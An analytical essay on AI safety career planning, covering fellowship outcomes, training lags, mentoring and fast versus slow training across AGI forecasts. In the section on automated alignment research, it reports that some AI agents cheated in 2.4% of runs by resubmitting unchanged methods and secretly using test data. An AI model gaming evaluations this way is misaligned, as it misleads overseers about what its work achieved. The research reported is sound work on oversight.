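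Some people do more than one fellowship. An analysis of 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes found that 12% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11% did another afterwards. 7% of MATS fellows went on to another, compared with 20% of those from ERA, a similar programme. People who do two in a row spend about six months in training, plus the wait between them.

A six-year PhD lasts nearly five times as long as MATS with a full year's extension. But many fellows already have advanced degrees. Of the 72 alumni who answered a 2024 MATS survey, 40% had a master's degree and 20% had a PhD. A fellowship that can train a physicist as a safety researcher in a year may take much longer to train someone who has just left school. Some fellows also do a PhD afterwards, including 22% of those who replied five months after the 2024 extension.

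### Where MATS alumni end up

MATS has published four figures for the share of its alumni who work in AI safety. They look similar but measure different things.

| Date | Who is counted | Time since taking part | Share in safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programmes (46% replied) | About six months to two years | 78% |
| December 2024 | 18 of the 36 people in one extension | Five months | 61% full-time, 22% partly |
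| January 2026 | Alumni of all programmes | Varies | About 80% |
| September 2026 | Alumni of all programmes | Varies | 75% |

The December 2024 figures are the most useful for estimating a training lag, because everyone in them had left MATS at the same time. About eleven months after joining, 11 of the 18 people who replied were working on safety full-time, four were doing some safety work and three had no job. The full-time share for the whole group would be 31% if none of the people who didn't reply were working on safety full-time, and 81% if all of them were.

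"Safety work" also covers several kinds of position. The 78% in the 2024 survey includes 49% who were working or interning on alignment and 29% who were doing independent research. In the December follow-up, a third were independent researchers, and MATS gives two figures, 6% and about 17%, for the share with jobs at established organisations. Most participants had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. An independent researcher can produce excellent work, but a planner shouldn't assume that a year of independent research is worth as much as a year in a good team.

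The 2025 survey also reports employment figures, but its table shows 83–100% of each group working at safety organisations, while its summary gives 50–80% or more. Because of this discrepancy, the figures are best left out of any model.

### What they would have done anyway

None of these figures measures how much difference MATS made. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. MATS scored them on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and made roughly 120 offers. If even a tenth of the applicants would have become safety researchers anyway, those 220 people could have filled every place. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, told the podcast Into AI Safety that alumni succeed partly because they were already "overdetermined to be great researchers" and partly because well-known mentors recommend them.

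Selection has also become stricter. In the comments on his 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reported that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Results from the early programmes may therefore be weak evidence about a fellow who joins now, and even weaker evidence about an average applicant.

Kidd has said that without MATS, junior researchers would probably apply for funding, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails. Some would succeed, so the programme should be judged by how much sooner or better its fellows work than they would have without it.

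The closest thing to such a measure is the fellows' own opinion. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. 14% said that MATS had brought publication forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six. One respondent thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job. These are guesses by people who enjoyed a programme that was free and paid them, and "possibly" can mean a wide range of probabilities.

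In 2023 the grantmaker's team surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. But the survey did not include people who attended the same programmes and then left the field. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. MATS could follow both groups, because its mentors already rank their applicants and keep waiting lists.

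How a programme helps also matters. In the 2025 survey, 32 people said that MATS had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that their mentor had given them a reference. Better skills raise output, but a better CV may just mean that one good applicant gets a job in place of another, which helps that person much more than it increases the total amount of safety research.

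### Too few people to supervise

Employers have more applicants than they can train. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that technical organisations were mainly short of senior people who could supervise others. Even a well-funded organisation can add only a few juniors per senior researcher before supervision gets worse. So most employers look for people who need little supervision, which usually means experienced researchers.

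Employers told MATS that three months of supervised work is often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close guidance, and that they wanted to observe candidates for longer. Some also suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but would produce less research.

Some jobs require more training than any fellowship provides. AI companies separate safety research from the work of building safety methods into their products. The product work requires senior software engineers with years of industry experience, and the companies mostly fill those jobs from their own staff. A beginner would need to train for a period closer to the length of a PhD than to the length of MATS.

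Looking for a job can take as long as the training. One experienced professional interviewed about trying to enter AI safety described an eight-stage, eight-month application for a job managing a small team. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. If the median arrival date is five years away, an eight-month wait reduces the expected value of later work by about 9%, so a planner should include job-search time in *L*.

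Supervision also reduces what a new researcher adds. Suppose a beginner produces 0.3 of an average researcher's output and takes up a tenth of the time of a supervisor with average output. The field gains only 0.2. If the supervisor is three times as productive as average, the field gains nothing until the beginner improves. Models that start a new researcher's contribution at a low positive number may therefore overestimate the first year.

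### Putting numbers on the ramp

In 2026, a university student published a calculator that estimates the value of a safety career. It multiplies a new researcher's time by 0.30 in each of the first two years, 0.70 in the third and fourth, and 0.80 from the fifth year on, where 1 is the average for the field. (The Center for AI Safety's QARY measures output against a scientist's peak instead.) The student expected to graduate in May 2029 and used a forecast that puts artificial general intelligence around 2033, which leaves 3.6 working years:

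0.30 + 0.30 + 0.70 + (0.6 × 0.70) = 1.72

Starting a year earlier would leave 4.6 working years:

0.30 + 0.30 + 0.70 + 0.70 + (0.6 × 0.80) = 2.48

The extra year adds 0.76 adjusted years, an increase of 44%, although it adds only 28% to the time worked. As in tlevin's policy example with a fixed arrival date, the extra year comes at the end of the career, when the researcher is more productive.

The multipliers look more precise than they are. They come from a 1989 study of tenured academics in Norway, in which the more productive half produced almost 85% of the output. The other half produced about 15%, or 0.30 of the average per person. The student assumed that junior safety researchers resemble this less productive half, and took the 0.70 multiplier from the estimated boundary between the halves. But the study compares established researchers with one another, so it doesn't show how much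 one person improves over time.

Other ramps are just as plausible, and they change the value of the extra year a lot.

| Yearly output, from the first year | Total in 3.6 years | Total in 4.6 years | Gain from starting a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 throughout | 2.9 | 3.7 | 28% |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.70, 0.70, 0.80 (calculator) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 44% |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 1.00 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 79% |

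These gains are large partly because the calculator uses a fixed arrival date of 2033. If 2033 is instead the median and the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a year's delay reduces expected output by about 10% on any of the three ramps, rather than by 22% to 44%.

Good training can also shorten the time a new researcher spends doing weaker work. Thomas Larsen, who took part in MATS in 2022 and 2023 and now works at the AI Futures Project, estimated that it had tripled the speed of learning compared with studying mathematical theory alone. This is one person's impression, but if a mentored year taught as much as even two ordinary ones, a new researcher would have one year at 0.30 instead of two, and the same 3.6 years would produce about 2.2 adjusted years instead of 1.7.

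The calculator's ramp makes the choice between tlevin's master's degree and a job close. Someone who starts work in January 2027 would have an average output of about 0.78 from 2029 to 2036, and their output in the first two years would be about 0.39 of that. With tlevin's threefold weight on early decisions, the job is better only if that fraction is above 0.4. The job would therefore be better for a slightly faster learner and the degree for a slightly slower one, assuming the pattern among Norwegian academics also holds for policy work.

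### Growth through mentoring

A researcher who trains others may add more than their own output, and their trainees may eventually train others too. Kidd argues that people who found organisations and training programmes have this multiplying effect, and that the field undervalues them. Each year, applications for MATS fellowships have grown by a factor of about 1.8, but the number of working researchers has grown by a factor of only 1.25.

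If the field grows 25% a year, the number of researchers doubles in about three years and grows sixfold in eight. Kidd discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger over eight years, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. Applications are growing fast enough to match even the higher rate, so a shortage of interested people isn't limiting the field's growth.

A separate count of staff at AI safety organisations gives similar growth for technical work, from an estimated 300 or so full-time staff in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or 26% a year. With governance and other non-technical staff included, the total rose from 400 to 1,100, or 40% a year. The count is a better guide to the trend than to the size of the field, because it leaves out many people who do safety research in ordinary university departments and AI companies, and heads of listed organisations can't always say which of their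 staff work on safety.

Growth helps only if AI doesn't arrive first. If the number of researchers grows by a factor of 1.25 each year and the yearly arrival chance is *h*, the expected number at work before arrival changes each year by a factor of

1.25 × (1 − h)

This equals 1 when *h* is 20%. If the chance of arrival is higher, the expected number shrinks, even though the field keeps growing until AI arrives.

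| Yearly arrival chance | Basis | Yearly change in expected researchers | After eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No deadline | 1.25 | 6.0 times |
| 5.6% | Ord's 2038 median | 1.18 | 3.8 times |
| 8.8% | Kidd's 2033 median | 1.14 | 2.8 times |
| 12.9% | Five-year median | 1.09 | 2.0 times |
| 20% | Break-even | 1.00 | 1.0 times |
| 31% | Low end of the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, if it stayed constant | 0.86 | 0.3 times |

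In January 2026, Kidd gave the 2033 median and a 20% chance of arrival by 2028 in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Building up the field is still worthwhile over eight years under that forecast, but under the AI Futures Project's newer forecast it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of arrival falls sharply after 2027.

The table counts researchers but doesn't measure how much each one adds. With logarithmic returns, 25% growth produces exactly the Center for AI Safety's 20% discount. A group of recruits that grows as fast as the field then adds the same value each year, because the extra people offset the decline in what each one adds. Any chance of arrival makes the group's expected value fall.

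### What one mentor adds

Mentoring accounts for only part of the field's growth. Some of that growth comes from new money and wider interest in AI, and some fellows would have become researchers without a mentor. Mentors also give up time they could spend on their own research.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. MATS has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each programme, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. If 75% of them stay in safety work, each mentor trains 0.9 of a researcher per programme. The student's calculator assumes that only 30% of a new researcher's work would not have happened otherwise, because someone else would often have filled the job. That 30% is a guess too, but it reduces the mentor's contribution to 0.27 of a researcher. Over 3.6 working years, with the calculator's ramp, this comes to

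0.27 × 1.72 = 0.46 adjusted years

Mentoring is then worthwhile if it takes less than about five and a half months of an average researcher's time. If AI arrives only one year after the fellow starts work, the limit is 0.27 × 0.30 = 0.08 years, or about four weeks. For a mentor who is three times as productive as average, both limits are a third as long.

This estimate could be far too low because a few fellows go on to start organisations that employ other researchers. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded safety organisations or research teams. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had about 19 staff in 2025. Its co-founder Marius Hobbhahn says it almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because the founders got to know one another's work there. But he was already doing a PhD in machine learning and independent alignment research before MATS, and many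 of Apollo's staff would presumably have found other safety jobs.

The estimate could also be too high. One commenter on Kidd's post warned that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, because people drift from important problems to easier, unimportant ones. Another thought that the typical MATS participant had become worse with each recent programme, and that half of them could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disputed this and said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. Both could be partly right, since someone can be skilled at running experiments and still choose the wrong ones. If half of new researchers work on problems that turn out not to matter, the time worth spending on each fellow also halves.

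Compounding also requires fellows to become mentors. The number of researchers would grow by a factor of 1.25 a year if each one added roughly one other every three years. If the median arrival date is five years away, there is a 66% chance that AI will not have arrived after three years, when the first recruits might begin to train others, and a 44% chance that it will not have arrived after six, when the next group might. A mentor who expects AI within three years should count only the people they train directly.

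## When AI systems do safety research themselves

The calculations so far count a year of human research in full until transformative AI arrives, and most count it as worthless after that. The real change will probably be less sudden, because AI already does some of the research. By the time of arrival, human researchers may have contributed very little for years, or each may be directing many AI agents and achieving far more than anyone does today. The general formula can represent this through the date weight, w(t), which would fall in the first case and rise in the second.

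### Problems with a measurable answer

AI has made the most progress on problems where a score shows whether a method works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix a small open model. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw the model's scores on several safety tests. Agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the small model significantly worse at general tasks.

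In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods reduced all ten alignment failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

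The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their scores and the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. But people also did much worse in an earlier experiment that gave them more time. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that nine agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

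Agents are also cheap to run. Chen and colleagues estimate that each one costs about $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore costs about $960, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results.

People still chose the ten failures and the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping that division of labour, with people deciding what to measure, agents searching for methods and people refining the best ones. Somebody also has to watch for cheating, which the team detected in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others secretly used test data.

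### Two tests of research judgement

If agents can find the methods, a researcher's judgement about what to work on may become more important. Two studies published two months apart seem to disagree about how good AI's research judgement is.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs in which one researcher confidently rated one proposal much higher than the other. Other researchers' scores matched that preference about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. With little reasoning effort, Fable 5 scored 48%.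 Swapping the order of the two proposals changed models' estimates of which one the researchers preferred by up to 25 percentage points.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) got a much better result from AI in *TasteVal*. They gave models eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip. The team recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who had the same coding agent and the same 40 hours of computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final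 results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the better of two safety proposals | Design a series of experiments on a given problem |
| Feedback during the task | None | A score for each solution |
| Standard | Researchers' preferences | Measured performance |
| Best model | 60%, against 77% for people | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |

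The two results are compatible, because TASTE tests whether a model can recognise a promising project before anyone has tried it, while TasteVal tests how well it makes progress once someone has chosen the problem and a way to measure success. TASTE did not include Claude Opus 5.5, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Claude Opus 5 did not do clearly better than chance on TASTE yet roughly matched the best experts on four of TasteVal's problems. Feedback probably explains part of the difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on those four problems, Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of that drop, and the experts had been able to see their scores.

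There is a similar split in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) find that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) finds nearly the opposite. It compares proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on the concrete approaches. This is weaker evidence about judgement, because predicting what other people will publish is a different skill from knowing what is worth doing.

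*TASTE* has a similar weakness, because a model with better judgement than the researchers could still score badly. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. One commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The 77% shows that experienced people share some views about research that models have not picked up, but it can't show that those views are right.

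### Whether AI multiplies or replaces researchers

AI companies already hand over a lot of their research work to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track this. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude investigated how people and AI had done about 15,000 tasks from the company's internal records, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each task was. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

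These are Claude's own ratings, and they cover all of Anthropic's AI research, not just safety. They also don't show how much more each person achieves. For a rough idea, suppose AI takes over a share *a* of a researcher's work and supervising it takes no time. The researcher can then do

1/(1 − a)

times as much. If the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of people's time, this comes to 1.35. To triple a researcher's output, AI would have to take over two-thirds of the work, and at 95% output would be 20 times as high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar argument: even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people who spend most of their time setting direction can each steer far more work.

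But supervision takes time. If checking the AI's work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a researcher whose work is 95% automated produces about 7 times as much as before, compared with 20 times if checking took no time. Experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of AI progress. Safety research may gain more, since it usually needs less computing power than training the most advanced models.

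METR found that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier pace, which also supports the idea that AI makes researchers more productive. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

The formula gives its highest multipliers just before people stop being useful. If people do only the last 5% of the work, each of them is extremely productive, but once AI can do that 5% too, an extra person adds nothing. So AI may make human researchers more productive before replacing them, though replacement still seems some way off for general research work. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard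 it expects of an employee.

### A gradual change before arrival

Suppose transformative AI arrives at the end of year 8, and AI begins to change what human researchers produce at the end of year 4. Someone who starts work at once has all eight years. Someone who trains for five years first has only years 6, 7 and 8. If human output after year 4 is *m* times what it was before, the second person produces this fraction of what the first does:

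3m / (4 + 4m)

The first three rows of the table use this formula. The other two add up the output year by year.

| Human output after year 4 | Start at once | Start after five years | Retained value | Break-even gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 6 | 1.5 | 25% | 4.0 |
| Does not change | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 2.7 |
| Triples | 16 | 9 | 56% | 1.8 |
| Falls steadily, to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 20% | 5.0 |
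| Triples for two years, then drops to zero | 10 | 3 | 30% | 3.3 |

AI can make long training much more or much less attractive without changing the arrival date. If human output halves, five years of training must make someone four times as productive to break even, but if it triples, 1.8 times is enough. However much human output rises, the retained value can't exceed 75%, because the trainee misses year 5, one of the four most productive years.

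The last row applies if people direct AI agents for a while and then lose that job too. Output triples for two years, but the trainee finishes in time for only one of them, and so does worse than if AI had changed nothing.

Someone who thinks productivity is equally likely to halve or triple should average the outputs, not the percentages. The immediate starter then produces 11 units on average and the trainee 5.25, or 48% as much. The trainee's share is higher than it would be if productivity stayed the same, because most of the expected output comes from the case where productivity triples.

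But tripled output may not be worth three times as much. If every researcher's output triples, each person's work is added to a much larger total. With the logarithmic returns used earlier for the Center for AI Safety's discount, the higher output and the larger total cancel, and the retained value goes back to 37.5%. With square-root returns, each person's work is worth about 1.7 times as much, and the trainee retains 48%.

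### Training in execution and in judgement

So far, both people in this example have the same skills. But AI may halve the output of someone who mainly runs experiments and triple the output of someone who can choose problems and direct agents. The table shows the output of the person who trains for five years relative to that of the person who starts immediately.

| | Immediate starter's output halves | Immediate starter's output triples |
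|---|---|---|
| Trainee's output halves | 25% | 9% |
| Trainee's output triples | 150% | 56% |

Spending five years learning to carry out experiments is a poor choice in both columns. Learning judgement for five years can be better than starting at once, but only if people learn it less well on the job. If the training always works, it is the better choice when fewer than 30% of immediate starters have learned good judgement by the end of year 4. If none of them have, the training must still work at least 60% of the time to be the better choice.

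There is little evidence that slow training is much better at teaching judgement. The researchers in TASTE had at most four years of safety experience, some only six months, and they still agreed with one another's preferences more than any model did. They came from MATS and from Constellation, an independent AI safety research centre, so some may have had PhDs, but the result gives no reason to think that a long degree is necessary. Agents may also make judgement quicker to learn, because a trainee who no longer has to write all the code can try more ideas in a year and see which ones work.

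"Judgement" covers several skills, and AI is catching up on them at different speeds. The Next Web reports that at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched a human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Together with AI's rapid progress on TasteVal, this makes designing experiments on a well-defined problem a risky skill to spend five years learning. Choosing the problem and deciding what would count as success look safer for now.

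Learning to run experiments is still useful, because people need that knowledge to check agents' work. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Someone who has never trained a model may not notice that an agent's improvement is noise, or that the agent has trained on the test data. It makes sense for most trainees to do a short period of hands-on research before specialising in directing and checking agents' work.

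### Which research to leave for AI

If AI will soon do some research much more cheaply, people may be wasting their time doing it now. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so time spent on well-specified problems takes researchers away from other work. Handing those problems to AI agents would free researchers for that other work. This adds to Ord's reasons for waiting, since later researchers would also have a large supply of cheap AI labour.

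In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives another reason to automate early. Making AI safe may take a lot of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and few. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests starting with empirical research, where experiments can test ideas. Automated researchers could then improve the methods people use to evaluate AI's work, which would make it safer to automate more of the research.

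*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues against relying on AI agents to do safety research. It considers a plan in which agents gather the evidence that each new generation of AI is safe, do more and more of the research, and take primary responsibility for it once they outperform people at every relevant task. It warns that researchers could come to believe that a severely misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. On this view, people can't leave the hardest problems until after automation, because they will need the answers to know whether to trust the automated research.

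Both sides can accept agents working on problems with reliable tests, but they disagree about whether those agents will help people check the harder work soon enough. Chen and colleagues' results don't settle this, because the team deliberately chose failures that existing tests could measure. They contrast these with problems such as scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge). The researchers' low initial agreement in TASTE suggests that people would struggle to check an agent's ideas on such problems. According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three automated projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, even narrower projects require good tools for people to inspect what agents did and decide whether the results are useful.

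Leaving work for AI also requires enough time between automation and arrival. Suppose a researcher has time for only one of two projects, and agents may later be able to do only the first. If there is an 80% chance that agents will finish the first project in time with results people can trust, leaving it to them loses 20% of its expected value, so the researcher should do the second if it is worth more than a fifth as much as the first. If the chance is 20%, because arrival follows soon after automation or nobody can check the results, the second project must be worth more than four-fifths as much.

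## Fast training, slow training and mixtures across arrival dates

A beginner has to commit to one way of training without knowing when AI will arrive. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023), Ryan Kidd of MATS proposed a quick way to choose. He had noticed that many newcomers concluded AI would arrive soon and probably end in disaster, then abandoned their other plans to do research that might help in time. He thought many of them lacked the experience to contribute much in so few years.

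### Kidd's rule

The method uses three possible dates for artificial general intelligence: 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each date, the person writes down how likely it is, what they would do if they were certain of it, and how much that plan would reduce the chance of disaster. They then multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest product. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.)

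This rule makes people consider how much impact they could have as well as which date is most likely. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2042 should still prepare for 2042 if they could achieve three times as much by then. But the rule can lead to the wrong choice, because it counts each plan only on the date it was made for. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the person is choosing between two plans.

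| Plan | Impact if 2027 | Impact if 2032 | Impact if 2042 | Expected impact | Highest single product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start research soon | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Train for a long time first | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Starting soon is the better plan if the arrival date is 2027 or 2032, with products of 1.5 and 1.6. Long training is better for 2042, with a product of 2.7, so someone following the rule would choose it. But its expected impact is an eighth lower than that of starting soon, because starting soon achieves something for every arrival date.

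The rule works for plans that are useless outside their own scenario, such as lobbying one particular government. Research training is rarely like that, since someone who learns quickly can still use the skills in 2042.

The answer also depends on how finely the person divides the future. One commenter expected AI within five years and asked why Kidd had not used 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd replied that his dates were only a sensible default. Suppose the person in the example replaces 2042 with 2037 and 2047, gives each a probability of 0.15, and expects the same impact for both as before. Long training's highest product is then only 1.35, so the rule favours starting soon, although nothing about the plans or the forecast has changed. Expected impact stays at 4.0 and 3.5. Comparing expected impact takes more guesses, since the person has to estimate every plan's impact for every date, but it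 avoids both problems.

### Revising the plan

Kidd wrote the post in half an hour, after a few hours of thought. He suggested that risk-averse people might prefer a plan that achieves something whichever of the three dates AI arrives on, or might set a minimum for what they achieve if it comes in 2027. They could also blend plans, since some research that can start now is good preparation for later research. He warned against adjusting the probabilities to justify a plan one already likes, and advised people to revisit their plan often.

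One commenter pointed out that revisiting a plan achieves little if following it produces no new evidence. Someone who plans as if AI were certain to arrive in 2042 has no reason to find out whether it is coming sooner, or whether they would be any good at research if it did. Another commenter suggested that anyone who expects to be a great researcher in ten years but has never tried research should do an internship or publish something before applying to graduate school.

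In the example, such a trial could raise the person's expected impact by more than a third, before subtracting the time and other resources it takes. Suppose long training suits only half of the people who try it. Those people achieve 4 if AI comes in 2032 and 18 if it comes in 2042, and the others achieve nothing. The averages are still 2 and 9, so without more information the person should start research soon and expect 4.0. If a short trial shows which group they are in, they can expect 7.0 from long training if it suits them and 4.0 from starting soon if it doesn't, or 5.5 on average.

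It is less clear how long to keep exploring. In a classic puzzle about choosing the best of a series of candidates, the rule is to spend the first 37% of the time only looking. A commenter with a median arrival date 15 years away applied this rule and got about five and a half years of exploration. But counting an earlier software job as exploration left three more years, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one. The rule also leaves out the value of any research a person could do while looking, because the only goal in the puzzle is to find the best candidate.

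Some commenters thought that beginners underestimate what they could do if AI comes soon, especially through governance or outreach. One added that a researcher seems more useful in a field of 300 than in a field of 1,500. With logarithmic returns, a researcher in the smaller field would be five times as useful.

Kidd also asked readers to consider what would happen if everyone followed his approach. One reply was that if everyone chose PhDs, the field would produce less research now. An adviser or funder who influences many people faces a different choice from a single student, because they can guide some people to each route.

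### Two routes and three arrival dates

Suppose AI arrives after 3, 8 or 20 years, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Fast trainees produce nothing for half a year and then 0.6 units of research a year. Slow trainees produce 0.2 units a year for five years and 1.5 units a year after that. These numbers are illustrative. Half a year is short even for fast training, since MATS with its extension takes 14 to 20 months from application to finish.

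| Arrival | Probability | Fast trainee's output | Slow trainee's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 40% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Year 8 | 35% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Year 20 | 25% | 11.7 | 23.5 |
| Expected units | | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| With leverage of 3, 1 and one third | | 4.35 | 4.6 |

Slow training produces over 50% more expected units than fast training. It produces less in the most likely scenario, but 73% of its expected output comes from the scenario in which AI takes 20 years, which has a 25% chance. With tlevin's multipliers for scenario leverage, slow training is only 6% better.

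Leverage also makes the choice much more sensitive to the forecast. If the chance of arrival in year 3 rises and the other two chances shrink in proportion, fast training becomes the better route once the year-3 chance passes 45% with leverage, compared with 86% without it. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts in the period before 2028 alone, so many people who accept their forecast would be above the 45% threshold.

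However, this choice matters little if AI arrives within a year, because by then a fast trainee has produced 0.3 units and a slow one 0.2. The gap is widest if AI arrives at the end of year 5, when the slow trainee has just finished training and is 1.7 units behind. After that the gap closes quickly, and slow trainees are ahead if AI arrives later than about year 7. A forecaster could help this student most by estimating the chance that AI arrives between years 2 and 7.

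One commenter on Kidd's post suggested planning in stages, following one strategy until 2027 and updating it if AI had not arrived by then. In this example, someone could train fast, work until the end of year 3 and begin slow training if AI has not arrived. If they produce 0.2 units a year during the slow training, as a beginner would, their totals for the three arrival dates are 1.5, 2.5 and 20.5 units. They do as well as a fast trainee if AI arrives in year 3, but badly if it arrives in year 8, just as they finish the slow training. Their expected output is 6.6 units, or 4.4 with leverage, which is worse than starting slow training at once.

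But a person with two and a half years of research experience would probably produce more during a PhD than a beginner. If they produce 0.3 units a year during the PhD, working first is about as good as slow training with leverage. At 0.4, working first scores 4.8 and is the best of the three routes. Without leverage, they would have to produce almost 0.7 units a year during the PhD, which is more than they produced before it.

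### When a mixture is best

Uncertainty about the arrival date does not by itself justify splitting a cohort between the fast and slow routes. If every unit of research is worth the same, an evenly split cohort has an expected output of 6.6 units per person, the average of the two routes, and sending everyone down the slow route would give a higher expected output.

A mixture can be best only if returns diminish. Suppose the value of a cohort's work is the logarithm of its total output by the time AI arrives. If a share *f* of the cohort trains fast, the average output per person is 0.6 + 0.9f by year 3, 5.5 − f by year 8 and 23.5 − 11.8f by year 20. The expected value is then

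V(f) = 0.4 × ln(0.6 + 0.9f) + 0.35 × ln(5.5 − f) + 0.25 × ln(23.5 − 11.8f)

This is highest when *f* is about 0.77. The last column below gives each mixture's equivalent output, which is the factor by which an all-fast cohort would have to multiply its output on every date to do equally well.

| Share training fast | Output by year 3 | Output by year 8 | Output by year 20 | Equivalent output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
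| 0% | 0.6 | 5.5 | 23.5 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 5.0 | 17.6 | 1.00 |
| 77% | 1.29 | 4.7 | 14.4 | 1.01 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 1.00 |

The best mixture is only 1% better than training everyone fast, and an even split is about as good as either, so a programme would gain almost nothing by planning its intake around the exact figure of 77%. The only clear mistake is to train everyone slowly, which leaves the cohort with very little if AI arrives in year 3.

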